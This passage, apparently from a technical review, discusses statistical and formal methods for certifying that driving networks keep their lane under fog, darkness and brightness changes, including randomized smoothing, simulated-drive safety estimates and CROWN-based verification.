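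The differences between the two methods on brightness and contrast are too small to matter, since the standard error of a 70% result on 500 images is about two percentage points.

Smoothing over brightness changes lowers accuracy only slightly. An ordinary classifier got 74.4% of the unaltered test images right, but only 18.4% when Li and colleagues searched for the worst brightness shift. Their smoothed classifier got 72.2% right on unaltered images and certified 70.0%. Accuracy fell much further for rotation, where pixel noise cut it to 46.2% on unaltered images.

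The 6% result uses narrower brightness and contrast ranges than the 62% result, so the two are not directly comparable. Korzh and colleagues explain that some combinations with translation "over smooth" the classifier, so the correct class often gets less than half the probability, in which case their method cannot certify anything. The other 94% of images are therefore uncertified rather than known failures. The problem with translation matters less for steering, where a sideways shift of the road is not a semantic transformation.

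Neither method can handle a transformation without a formula. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a second network to imitate such a transformation. Their opening example is snow. One part of the network encodes the strength, another encodes the image, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the altered picture. Adding extra random noise to that sum makes the imitation behave like a resolvable transformation. The certified radius shrinks by a factor that depends only on the imitation network, so the base classifier's weights can remain private. Strictly, the certificate covers only the imitation, but Hao and colleagues bound the approximation error and judge its effect negligible.

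Li and colleagues tested fog and snow, but without certificates, among about 20 kinds of artificial damage applied to ImageNet photographs at the highest severity. A classifier smoothed for blur, brightness, contrast and translation got 21.9% of the photographs right, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary classifier and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no guarantee.

### Why steering needs a median

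A steering network outputs a number, so there is no winning class. The sampled outputs can be averaged instead, but the guarantee for the average is loose. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that this guarantee depends on the lowest and highest values the network could ever output. On CARLA's steering scale from −1 to 1, suppose the average is 0.10, σ is 0.3 and the brightness shift is 0.15. The guarantee then allows the average to move anywhere between −0.29 and 0.47, even if every sampled output was between 0.09 and 0.11.

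The median avoids this problem because a few extreme outputs barely affect it. Let Λ be the 69.1st percentile of the outputs, so that 69.1% of random brightness shifts give a steering output below Λ. A shift of 0.15 is half of σ, and Φ⁻¹(0.691) is 0.5. By the inequality above, at least Φ(0.5 − 0.5) = 50% of outputs are therefore below Λ after the shift, so the new median cannot exceed Λ. The same argument with the 30.9th percentile gives a lower bound. For any shift up to 0.15 in either direction, the median stays between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the outputs on the original image.

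For a shift of up to δ, the two percentiles are Φ(−δ/σ) and Φ(δ/σ). Chiang and colleagues proved this for pixel noise and used it to certify the positions of boxes drawn around detected objects. The result also applies to brightness shifts because they are additive.

As an invented example, suppose the median steering is 0.101 and the two percentiles are 0.094 and 0.107. Then no brightness shift up to 0.15 can move the median by more than 0.007, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. But if the sampled outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the median could move by 0.025, so the certificate fails. The bound is tighter when the base network's steering varies less, so training the network on images with random brightness shifts should help.

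### Sampling the percentiles

Nobody knows the two percentiles exactly, so the engineer has to estimate them from samples. Sort the n sampled outputs from smallest to largest. The q-th smallest is at or above the true percentile p unless q or more samples fall below that percentile, so the probability that it is a valid upper limit is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{q-1} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The engineer picks the smallest q for which this reaches 97.5%, and does the reverse for the lower limit. Together, the two limits hold with 95% confidence:

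| Samples | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22nd smallest | 79th smallest |
| 1,000 | 280th smallest | 721st smallest |
| 10,000 | 2,995th smallest | 7,006th smallest |

With 100 samples, the certificate has to use a much wider part of the output distribution than an ideal certificate would, but with 10,000 it is almost as tight as possible. The guarantee covers every brightness shift up to 0.15, but unlike a bound computed from the network's weights, it holds only at a given confidence level.

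The car also has to estimate its median from samples every time it steers. With 100 samples, the estimate falls between the true 40th and 60th percentiles about 95% of the time. Allowing for this sampling error as well as the brightness shift widens the range from the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles to the 22.6th and 77.4th. At five steering commands a second, the estimate would fall outside the 40th to 60th percentiles about once every four seconds, so a real system would need more samples or a wider allowance.

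### What smoothing did to trajectory predictors

In 2026, several groups smoothed trajectory predictors, networks that forecast where another road user will go. They added noise to the road user's recorded movements, not to camera images, so their results don't cover weather. But these networks output paths, as many driving networks do, and the studies show the drawbacks smoothing can have.

The effect of smoothing on accuracy depends on the network. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of each input. On real roundabout traffic, smoothing raised the average error of one predictor, Trajectron++, from 0.116 m to 0.341 m. When small deliberate changes to the other car's past movements raised the unsmoothed error to 4.989 m, smoothing cut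 it to 1.405 m. For a second predictor, ADAPT, smoothing with a different kind of noise slightly lowered the error on unaltered data, from 0.537 m to 0.494 m. They say smoothing takes little computation but give no run times, and they did not compute certificates.

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computed certificates for predictions of where pedestrians will walk. As the noise increased, one predictor's average error rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m, while another's fell from 0.27 m to 0.21 m. Each certificate for the best of 20 predicted paths required 10,000 noisy copies of the input, which took so long that the tests were limited to 500 examples per dataset. The paper picked the best path using the pedestrian's actual future movements, which a car on the road would not know.

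Their stricter certificate covers every path the network might predict. For one pedestrian, it could not certify the predictor MemoNet at all with an allowed error of 2 m, but with 5 m it could certify changes of up to 0.56 m to the recorded positions. Two other predictors reached 0.73 m at every allowed error from 2 m to 5 m, the highest value possible with 1,000 samples and noise of 0.3 m, even if every sample was safe.

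Averaging can also combine several good paths into a bad one. A car approaching an obstacle might reasonably steer left or right by the same amount, but the average of the two steers straight into it. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, group similar predictions, smooth each group separately, and pick a group at random with probability proportional to its size. They tested this on 200 driving-simulator cases in which a driver either turned left in front of an oncoming car or waited. The oncoming car proceeded if the predictor put the chance of waiting above 95%, and they counted that decision as risky if the driver actually turned. Plain averaging led to risky decisions in 7.5% of cases, averaging after discarding extreme predictions in 16.5%, and grouping in 2.5%.

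For a single steering number, the median is always near one of the base network's actual outputs, so it rarely falls between the two options. But if the base network steers left in 51% of samples and right in 49%, a tiny change in the scene can flip the median from one to the other. The certificate would correctly show this, since the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles would be on opposite sides of the obstacle. Grouping would keep both options, but each extra group can loosen the guarantee, and the car would still have to choose one.

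### Applying it to weather on a driving network

None of these studies certified a driving network against weather. Certification against brightness changes is the closest to being ready, but real cameras saturate. If a patch of sky at 0.95 gets brighter by 0.15, the camera records 1.0, not 1.10, and two brightness shifts no longer combine into a single shift. The certificates of Li and colleagues don't account for this clipping.

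Large changes in light are also hard to certify. Certifying a shift of 0.75, roughly the change in a patch of sky from day to night, between the same two percentiles would take a σ of 1.5. Clipping would then turn about half of the random copies solid black or solid white. A uniform shift also can't represent headlights, which brighten only part of the image.

Fog is more promising mathematically because it is additive. Under Koschmieder's law, adding fog of density β₁ and then β₂ gives the same image as adding β₁ + β₂ at once. Like blur, fog can only be added, never removed. For blur, Li and colleagues found that noise from an exponential distribution, which is never negative, certified larger ranges than Gaussian noise. But the car would have to add random extra fog to each camera image while driving, which requires knowing the distance to everything in view. The engineer would also have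 to compare the network's response to this added fog with its response to rendered fog beforehand.

The method for rotation doesn't need distances, because the car adds only pixel noise. It would also work for fog modeled as a straight-line blend between a clear render and a foggy one. If the two renders have 7,056 numbers each and typically differ by 0.3 per number, the Euclidean distance between them is 0.3 × √7,056, or 25.2. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, testing 505 evenly spaced fog strengths would put every strength within 0.025 of a tested one. The network's median output at any strength would then lie between the 46th and 54th percentiles of its outputs at the nearest tested strength. At 10,000 samples per tested strength, this takes about five million network runs per camera position. But in 50 m fog, noise of 0.25 is about four times the contrast between lane paint and asphalt at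 30 m, so the smoothed network might fail to detect the lane.

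## Estimating the safety of whole drives in simulation

Nearly all the bounds so far concern one camera image at a time. Engineers can't work out the chance of a bad drive from the failure rate on single images, so they simulate whole drives and count how many go wrong.

### Why the rate per frame is not enough

Suppose a network exceeds its steering tolerance on 0.1% of frames in fog. At five steering commands a second, a drive of 200 seconds has 1,000 frames. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be

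$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Neighbouring frames are not independent. If failures come in blocks of 50 frames, or ten seconds, a 1,000-frame drive has only 20 independent chances to fail. At a failure rate of 0.1% per frame, it then has a 2% chance of containing a failure. In the extreme cases, one drive in a thousand fails on every frame, or every drive fails on exactly one. The same per-frame rate is therefore compatible with anything from 0.1% to 100% of drives containing a failure.

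Even with the correct figure, we would not know whether the car is safe. A bad command lasts a fifth of a second and the next one may correct it, so many failures are harmless. But small errors in the same direction can add up. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, describe a case in which the steering error always stayed below 1° and the car still strayed by more than 1.5 m.

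One study compared two ways of testing three publicly available steering networks. For each scenario, it measured the network's steering error on a fixed sequence of images, then let the network drive in a commercial simulator, PreScan. The two tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios, depending on the network. Networks that made large errors on the fixed images always committed serious violations in the simulator too, so the disagreements were all drives that failed after the network had passed the image test.

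Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the image test could replace the drive, but found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. The scenarios varied road shape, traffic and weather together, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of weather.

Part of the disagreement comes from closed-loop driving, in which each output moves the car and so determines the next image. Once the car has drifted half a metre, its camera views the road from a position that may not appear in a recording of a careful driver. Michelmore and colleagues describe a related problem with estimating safety from another driver's decisions, since the network under test might rarely reach the same positions.

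### One drive as one sample

The solution is to treat a whole simulated drive as a single sample. The tester first declares a safe region, such as the area between the lane edges, and a time limit. Let ω(k) be the state of the car and its surroundings at time step k, X the set of safe states, and T the last time step. The drive is safe if ω(k) is in X at every step, and the quantity to estimate is

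$$\eta_1 = P\big(\omega(k) \in X \ \text{for all } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T\big).$$

Each drive either passes or fails, so the sample-size formula for images also applies to drives. Estimating the pass rate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 drives. The frames within a drive can depend on each other in any way, because only the drives have to be independent.

Simulating whole drives takes much longer, though. If the simulator runs in real time, 738 drives of 200 seconds take 41 hours. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours of simulation for just over 700 scenarios.

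The tester should count a drive as safe only if the car stays inside the safe region and reaches the end of the route. Without the second condition, a car that never moves would count as safe, because it stays inside the region until time runs out. The tester also has to state which parts of the road count. Ghalan and colleagues, for instance, exclude the two intersections on their arterial road from every measurement.

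Counting only collisions can also waste drives, because collisions are rare. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an illustrative example that counts near misses instead, with 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25% (95% interval about 1.6% to 2.9%). Near misses are easier to measure, but a tester still has to show how they relate to crashes.

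### The Oxford roundabout test

Michelmore and colleagues applied this method to driving networks in CARLA, in a study published at a peer-reviewed robotics conference in 2020. The first author's doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (Falconmore, 2022), adds results for each kind of weather.

The networks were Bayesian versions of PilotNet. Ordinary training gives a network one set of weights. Bayesian training gives a probability distribution over sets of weights, in which sets that explain the training data well are more probable. Drawing several sets and running the same image through each shows how much the answers vary. Nobody can calculate the exact distribution for a network like this, so the team compared three approximations:

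- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws one set of weights after another, using simulated physics to decide where to move next. With enough draws it converges on the true distribution, but it is slow.
- Variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights. It runs much faster, but its answer is only as good as that assumed shape.
- Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units on every run, so each run uses a slightly different network.

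Only the last few layers had random weights. The convolutional layers, which process the image first, had fixed weights in all three versions. If rain distorted their output, sampling the weights could capture uncertainty only about how the later layers should use it.

The networks took a greyscale image of 64 by 48 pixels and chose among steering intervals 0.1 wide on CARLA's scale from −1 to 1. The car followed the most probable interval. The steering output therefore either stays the same or changes by at least 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.02 would mean that the choice must not change at all. A test of whole drives avoids this problem because it measures only where the car goes.

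All the training images came from clear weather at noon. For the test, the team placed the car about 10 m from a roundabout, where it had to take the first exit without crossing the safety boundaries. They repeated this in clear weather, in dimmer afternoon light and in rain. These are the estimated probabilities of a safe drive, as Falconmore gives them for each condition and as the original study gives them overall:

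| Approximation | Clear | Afternoon | Rain | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The overall figures have a margin of 0.05. Two of them are the plain averages of the three conditions. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the average is 0.757 but the overall figure is 0.766, and neither account explains the small difference. Dropout scores 0.87 without rain.

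The network with a perfect record in its training weather failed every time in the rain. Michelmore and colleagues think retraining it in all weathers would probably restore the perfect score, but they did not test this. They suggest using the safety estimates to decide which conditions need more training data, which seems a sound use whatever the exact margin.

A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how bad each failure was. The variational network mostly failed by veering into the centre lane of the roundabout, whereas the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network hit the kerb and side wall. Falconmore describes the first kind of failure as arguably safer.

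### The missing confidence level

The study gives the formula behind its margin, which works for any confidence the tester chooses, but it does not state which confidence the team chose or how many drives they ran. A margin of 0.05 takes 600 drives at 90% confidence, 738 at 95% and 1,060 at 99%, so without either number a reader can't tell which confidence level applies to the ±0.05. The study also uses the word "confidence" for the accepted chance of error, so a smaller value there is better.

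Falconmore gives a partial answer. One set of roundabout results used 273 drives for a margin of 0.075, which implies a confidence of about 91% under the formula. If the team used the same confidence throughout, which is a guess, a margin of 0.05 would have taken about 614 drives. The thesis does not state a confidence level either. Falconmore reports that a roundabout test on this scale takes about an hour and a half on one desktop graphics processor, so repeating it with a declared confidence would be quick.

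It is also unclear whether the margin applies to each weather condition or only to the average. If the team split 738 drives equally, each condition would get 246, and the margin for that condition alone would be 0.087. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 in all three conditions, with 95% confidence overall, takes 958 drives in each, or 2,874 in total.

The margin also covers only the variation between these drives. The network's decision is deterministic for a given image and the weather was fixed, so the drives must have differed because of the simulator or the random draws of weights used to find the most probable steering. The margin therefore doesn't cover a different roundabout or heavier rain.

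### What a pooled score hides

Dropout's score of 0.58 is an average over the tested conditions and does not match its success rate in any of them. A network that succeeded 58% of the time in every weather would get the same score, but it would be unsafe everywhere, whereas an operator could keep the dropout network off the road in rain. Dropout also ranks first in clear weather and last in rain. Weighting the average by how often each weather occurs would change the score but still hide these differences.

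Pooling also gives wrong answers for longer trips. Suppose a route has five such roundabouts, the weather stays the same throughout, and failures are otherwise independent. Raising the pooled score to the fifth power gives a 6.6% chance of a safe trip. The dropout network actually gets through all five every time in clear weather, 22% of the time in the afternoon and never in rain, for an average of 41% across the three conditions. The pooled estimate is about six times too low because it assumes the weather changes at random between roundabouts.

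More recent work reports results for each condition separately. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They varied the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and type of road user. Going from day to night cut performance by about 31%, while moderate rain cut it by about 7%. The losses did not add up when conditions changed together. Some changes partly offset each other, while changing the season and time of day together was especially harmful. A tester therefore can't estimate the loss on a snowy night by adding the separate losses from darkness and snow.

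In these tests, the success rate in unfamiliar conditions varied widely with the type of network. A small convolutional network succeeded in 40.4% of drives on average. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 57.2%. A transformer given features from BLIP-2, a large model already trained on general images, reached 88.5%, but each decision took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 20 mph travels 21 m. With CLIP, another pretrained model, the success rate was 86.4% and each decision took roughly 67 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for five commands a second.

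Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 drives per configuration, so by Hoeffding's inequality the margin of error for one configuration is 0.14 at 95% confidence. That is small enough to detect the loss at night, but not a 7% loss in rain unless the tester averages over many configurations. Many published results come with no margin of error. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public papers on end-to-end driving report better benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees.

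### Confidence in one decision

Michelmore and colleagues also measured what they call real-time decision confidence. This is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights, given the current image, would steer within ε of the command the car is about to follow. If 72 of 100 drawn networks do, the estimate is 0.72.

The safety of a drive is a probability over simulated drives, which the tester estimates before the car goes on the road. Decision confidence is instead a probability over the network's weights, and the car can estimate it while moving. It can be high even when the car is unsafe, because all the sampled networks could agree on a command that leads into a wall.

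The team used it to stop the car. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead on a single road and first watched how each network's uncertainty behaved on the approach. They then set the rules:

- If confidence falls below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator.
- If it falls below 0.6, the car brakes and asks the operator to take over.
- If confidence is at least 0.7 but mutual information exceeds 0.45, the car slows down. Mutual information is high when the drawn networks are individually sure of their answers but disagree with each other.

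With variational inference, the estimated safety in an unfamiliar setting rose from 0.00 to 0.90, each with a margin of 0.05. In the setting where the network had trained, the estimated safety stayed at 1.00 and the car never signaled for help.

This is a large improvement, but it comes from the warning system and the brakes, not better steering. According to Falconmore's labels, the unfamiliar setting was a new location, so the 0.90 is not evidence about fog or darkness. The team demonstrated the result on one network with a stationary obstacle, and they chose the thresholds after watching the networks approach an obstacle, so other hazards would need their own tests.

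Estimating confidence on the road takes samples too. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues used 128 runs per image to keep up with a simulator that sent about six frames a second. With 128 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.12 at 95% confidence, which is more than the gap between the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6. The car could therefore brake when it should only slow down, or the reverse. The 2018 study also found changes in mutual information up to five seconds before crashes, or about 34 m of warning at its typical speed of 15 mph.

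In the obstacle test, the warnings came later. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network began to give them about 20 m before a collision, and most came at around 17 m, both in clear noon weather and at a rainy sunset. Whether this is early enough depends on the car's speed. If a wet road allows braking at 4 m/s², a car at 20 mph stops in 10 m, but a car at 30 mph needs 22.5 m, not counting any delay.

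A network that is confident but wrong may give no warning. Falconmore concludes that variational inference is the most suitable of three methods for avoiding collisions, because dropout may underestimate uncertainty and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for all but small datasets.

Later studies have changed how the car is warned and how it responds. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares dropout with ensembles of 2 to 120 separately trained copies of the original PilotNet as ways to estimate uncertainty. It sets thresholds by fitting a probability distribution to the uncertainty scores from ordinary driving, rather than by inspection, and measures false alarms on ordinary runs. Networks with dropout rates above 0.40 could not complete a lap.

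In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the car slows down as its uncertainty grows. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a safety filter, a program that can override the network's commands and that becomes more cautious when confidence falls. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a second network tries to reproduce each input, which it does badly when the input is unfamiliar. The test used a simulated racing car with laser range scans, not a camera. Without the filter, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps on the kind of track for which the filter's assumptions held, and in every lap on other kinds of track.

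### Building a drive estimate from image rates

Instead of simulating every drive, an engineer can measure how often the network fails in each situation and calculate how those failures would combine over a drive. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) tests this on automatic emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, where a YOLO network detects an obstacle ahead. The researchers first drove toward the obstacle at constant speed and recorded how often the network detected it at each distance. They divided the distances into bins and used the detection rates to build a probabilistic model of the braking system. Finally, they ran the real controller in the simulator to see how often it was actually safe.

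Whether the calculation was reliable depended on how it handled sampling error in the measured detection rates. When the model treated those rates as exact, its answer did not contain the true safety probability at any bin width. Confidence intervals from a fitted logistic regression curve failed for narrow bins. The researchers' method, which widens the detection probabilities to allow for sampling error, gave a range that contained the confidence interval for the true safety probability at every bin width.

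This works because emergency braking depends largely on distance and speed. Steering through fog also depends on the car's position in the lane, its heading, the bend ahead and the density of the fog, so a model with a bin for every combination would need far more data. The errors that matter in steering are small ones that persist over many frames, rather than missed detections.

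## Turning steering bounds into lane-keeping evidence

To show that a limit on the steering change keeps the car in its lane, an engineer needs the lane width, a model of how the car turns, and an estimate of how long a steering error lasts. Ghalan and colleagues used these to set the tolerance for their worst-case bounds, then compared the resulting certificates with simulated laps. Other groups pass the network's uncertainty to a controller built to tolerate it, or include the car's motion in the calculation.

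### From lane width to a steering limit

The lanes on both simulated roads are 3.5 m wide, and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m of room on each side.

The kinematic bicycle model treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel that roll without sliding sideways. At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, a small steering angle δ turns the car at a rate of about vδ/L. Suppose fog adds a constant error Δδ to the steering. After t seconds the car's heading is wrong by (v/L)Δδt, and the car moves sideways at about v times that angle. Adding up the sideways motion over T seconds gives

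$$y(T) = \int_0^T \frac{v^2}{L}\,\Delta\delta\; t\,dt = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

Setting y(T) to 0.668 m and solving for Δδ gives the largest steering error that keeps the car in its lane. With v = 8.94 m/s (20 mph), L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, this error is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70° full lock, so the tolerance τ is 0.0120.

The limit is inversely proportional to the square of both speed and error duration T. At 40 mph it would drop to 0.21° if errors lasted equally long, and at 20 mph with errors lasting 1.5 s it would rise to 1.28°. T is the time a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, and it cannot be measured from the road or the car. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it on the highway, from the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and reused the value on the arterial road.

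The derivation overstates the tolerance in two ways. By the time a constant error has carried the car 0.668 m sideways, the car points 4.6° away from the lane, so the front corner of a car 4.7 m long is already about 19 cm over the line. The formula also leaves the full 0.668 m for errors caused by weather. On the arterial, the network trained only in clear weather let the car stray by up to 0.42 m even in clear conditions. If fog pushed the car further in the same direction at that point, only 0.25 m would remain, and the tolerance would be 0.0045 instead of 0.0120.

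### The networks and the laps

The car drives the highway loop in both directions. The arterial is a single lap of 1.42 miles. It has more straight road than the highway (74–79% against 51–56%) but tighter corners, with a minimum radius of 22–27 m against 45–63 m. The network only steers, and a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph.

The steering labels came from a pure-pursuit controller, a program that steers toward a point ahead on a known route. A large PilotNet-style network first learned to copy the controller, then drove the route itself. Where the network strayed from the route, the controller supplied the steering needed to recover, and the team added those frames to the training set. Small networks then learned from the large one and went through the same cycle.

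Each road has two small networks, one trained only on clear conditions (clear-trained) and one trained on clear, fog, night and low-sun conditions (mixed-trained). The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, respectively. The arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888 because they needed a larger input image to pass the driving tests.

The team verified a network only if it had held its lane in every condition it had trained on. The mixed-trained networks therefore had to drive clean laps before verification, so any failure to certify one of them was bound to conflict with how it had driven.

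For each network and condition, the car drove three laps with the rendered weather at full strength, and the case failed if the car left its lane at any point. If laps varied at random, three clean laps would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure on any one lap is below 63%. But the team had set up the simulator to make laps repeatable, so the three laps are more a check for software faults than a random sample.

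### Ten agreements and two refusals

The verifier works at positions along the lap, which the study calls poses. There are 133 on the arterial, 1.6 seconds or about 14 m apart. At each one, the team joined the clear and bad-weather renders by the straight-line blend described earlier, cut the strength range into 16 intervals and bounded the steering change on each with CROWN. They then averaged the changes along the lap. A network gets its certificate if no choice of strengths, one for each pose, pushes the average outside the tolerance:

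$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_P}\left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le \tau.$$

Each strength affects only its own term in the sum, so the largest possible average is the average of the largest changes at each pose. Computing a bound over so many combinations therefore takes only a few minutes, about as long as driving one case.

The clear condition is the reference, so its certificates are empty. These are the other twelve cases, with the car's largest distance from the lane centre converted to metres:

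| Road | Network | Condition | Laps | Largest offset | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear-trained | Fog | Pass | 0.40 m | Certified |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Night | Fail | Left lane | Refused |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Low sun | Fail | Left lane | Refused |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Fog | Pass | 0.11 m | Certified |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Night | Pass | 0.26 m | Certified |
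| Highway | Mixed-trained | Low sun | Pass | 0.16 m | Certified |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Fog | Fail | Left lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Night | Fail | Left lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Low sun | Fail | Left lane | Refused |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Fog | Pass | 0.59 m | Refused |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Night | Pass | 0.30 m | Refused |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Low sun | Pass | 0.67 m | Certified |

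Ten of the twelve verdicts match how the car drove in the laps. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not certify the network, which is a safer error than certifying a network that leaves its lane. No certified network left its lane, but only five were certified.

The team chose T using laps on the highway, which weakens the evidence from the six matches there. But every highway verdict stays the same across a 1.7-fold range of T, which is a 2.9-fold range of tolerance. The lap average therefore separates the passing and failing highway cases by a wide margin.

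The method matched four of the six cases on the arterial, which is the independent test. Refusing every case would have matched three. The extra match was the mixed-trained network in low sun, which the verifier certified even though the network used all 0.67 m of its room. The verifier refused to certify the same network at night, although it never strayed more than 0.30 m.

### Failures at intermediate strength

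On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering change is 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun. A bound computed only for the rendered weather would have certified both. But the team also searched the strengths in between and found changes of 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. Checking only full strength therefore does not bound the steering change, which can peak partway along the blend. The worst single strength was well away from the rendered condition in four of the six arterial cases and in none of the highway cases.

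The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to these peaks. That does not follow, because the laps ran at s = 1 and the car in full fog never received an image at s = 0.41. At s = 1, the criterion would have passed the clear-trained network in both fog and low sun, although the network failed every lap in each. Low sun on the highway seems to be a third case, because there only strengths that vary along the road took the average outside the tolerance. The verifier's refusals were right, but they were based on images that the car never received during the laps.

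Something else must have caused the car to leave the lane. The error on one bend may have been much larger than the lap average, the car may have drifted to positions where the team had captured no images, or its clear-weather error may have already put it closer to the lane edge. The published figures don't distinguish these explanations. An easy first test would be to compare the steering change where each lap failed with the lap average.

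Driving at intermediate strength would test the peaks. At every step, the simulator would have to render the clear and foggy views from the car's current position and feed the network their blend. The fog peak of 1.01 is barely outside the tolerance, and would be inside it if the fitted duration were 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s.

### Weather that changes at every pose

The two refusals that disagree with the laps are for the mixed-trained network in fog and at night on the arterial. No single fog or night strength applied to the whole road takes the network out of tolerance. But the team found strengths, different at each pose, that take the average to 1.179 in one case and −1.210 in the other. The network actually steers that way on those blended images, so a tighter calculation would still not certify either case.

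Real weather is unlikely to follow these profiles. Fog comes in banks, but its density doesn't jump every 14 m to whatever value pushes the steering furthest to the same side, and darkness is even less likely to vary that way. CARLA applies each condition uniformly along the road, so no lap could have tested these profiles.

An engineer could allow the strength to move by at most one-sixteenth of its range between neighbouring poses. The 16 intervals at each pose then form a grid with 133 columns, and a simple program can find the worst path through it by keeping the largest running total for each interval. The verifier has already computed all the numbers this needs. The answer would fall between the single-strength and unrestricted results, and would describe a fog bank much better than either.

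The refusals also depend on the fitted duration. Ghalan and colleagues point out that their highway range for T includes 1.5 s, a typical time for a driver to react to a surprise. At 1.5 s, the two profiles shrink to 0.78 and 0.80 of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues show stable verdicts only for the highway.

Some evidence suggests that the refusal in fog reflects a real weakness. The large network that taught the small ones used 70–77% of the available room in fog on the arterial. The team also trained sixteen more mixed-trained networks and drove them for 83 laps against a stricter pass mark. None passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. Ghalan and colleagues ruled out network size, image resolution and an unlucky training run as explanations, leaving the road itself as the remaining one.

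### What a lap average can hide

The tolerance is the steering error that would take the car to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds. The verifier compares it with an average over 133 poses, which span about 213 seconds of driving. A two-second bias on one stretch can have little effect on that average.

Suppose fog shifts the steering by about 4.2°, five times the tolerance, at two neighbouring poses on one bend and has no effect anywhere else. On the bicycle model, the car crosses the lane edge in 1.85/√5 = 0.83 seconds. The shift averaged over the lap is only 10/133, or 0.075, of the tolerance, so the network is still certified. The shift at those two poses could reach 0.8 of full lock before the average reached the tolerance.

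Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the average. A network that can't detect the lane lines in fog may well steer closer to straight ahead, so it would err to the left on right-hand bends and to the right on left-hand ones. Much of that error would cancel on a road with both kinds of bend, and an arterial that is three-quarters straight would dilute the rest. This may be why the clear-trained network looked acceptable at full strength and still left the lane, although the study doesn't give the pose-by-pose figures needed to check this.

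The team chose averaging because their first test, which used only the single worst frame, rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the opposite order from their lap results. No threshold could fix the ranking. A steering spike that reverses within a few frames hardly moves the car, and averaging removes it while keeping an error that persists in one direction. This argument rules out judging by one frame, but it does not require averaging over the whole lap.

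A window as long as the error in the derivation would fit the physics better. For an error that changes over time, the sideways drift is

$$y(T) = \frac{v^2}{L}\int_0^T (T-t)\,\Delta\delta(t)\,dt.$$

Early steering errors cause more drift because the car spends longer on the wrong heading. An engineer could put the verifier's upper and lower limits at each moment into this formula, for every 1.85-second stretch of the lap, and require the drift to stay below 0.668 m. Each stretch currently contains only one or two poses, which is too few for this check. Verifying every steering command would take about 1,064 poses and 17,024 CROWN calculations, eight times the present number and perhaps half an hour of computing. Some networks that drive cleanly would probably fail the check, as some failed the worst-frame test, and only driving laps can show how many.

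Even then, the certificate would cover only the positions where the team captured images, not those that a drifting car reaches.

### Passing an interval to a robust controller

One way around the problem is to leave the steering to a conventional controller and use the network to estimate road conditions. In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) use a network to estimate the tyres' cornering stiffness from a camera image. Cornering stiffness is the sideways force a tyre produces per radian of slip. In their tables it ranges from 80,000–120,000 newtons per radian on a sunny day down to 20,000–40,000 in snow.

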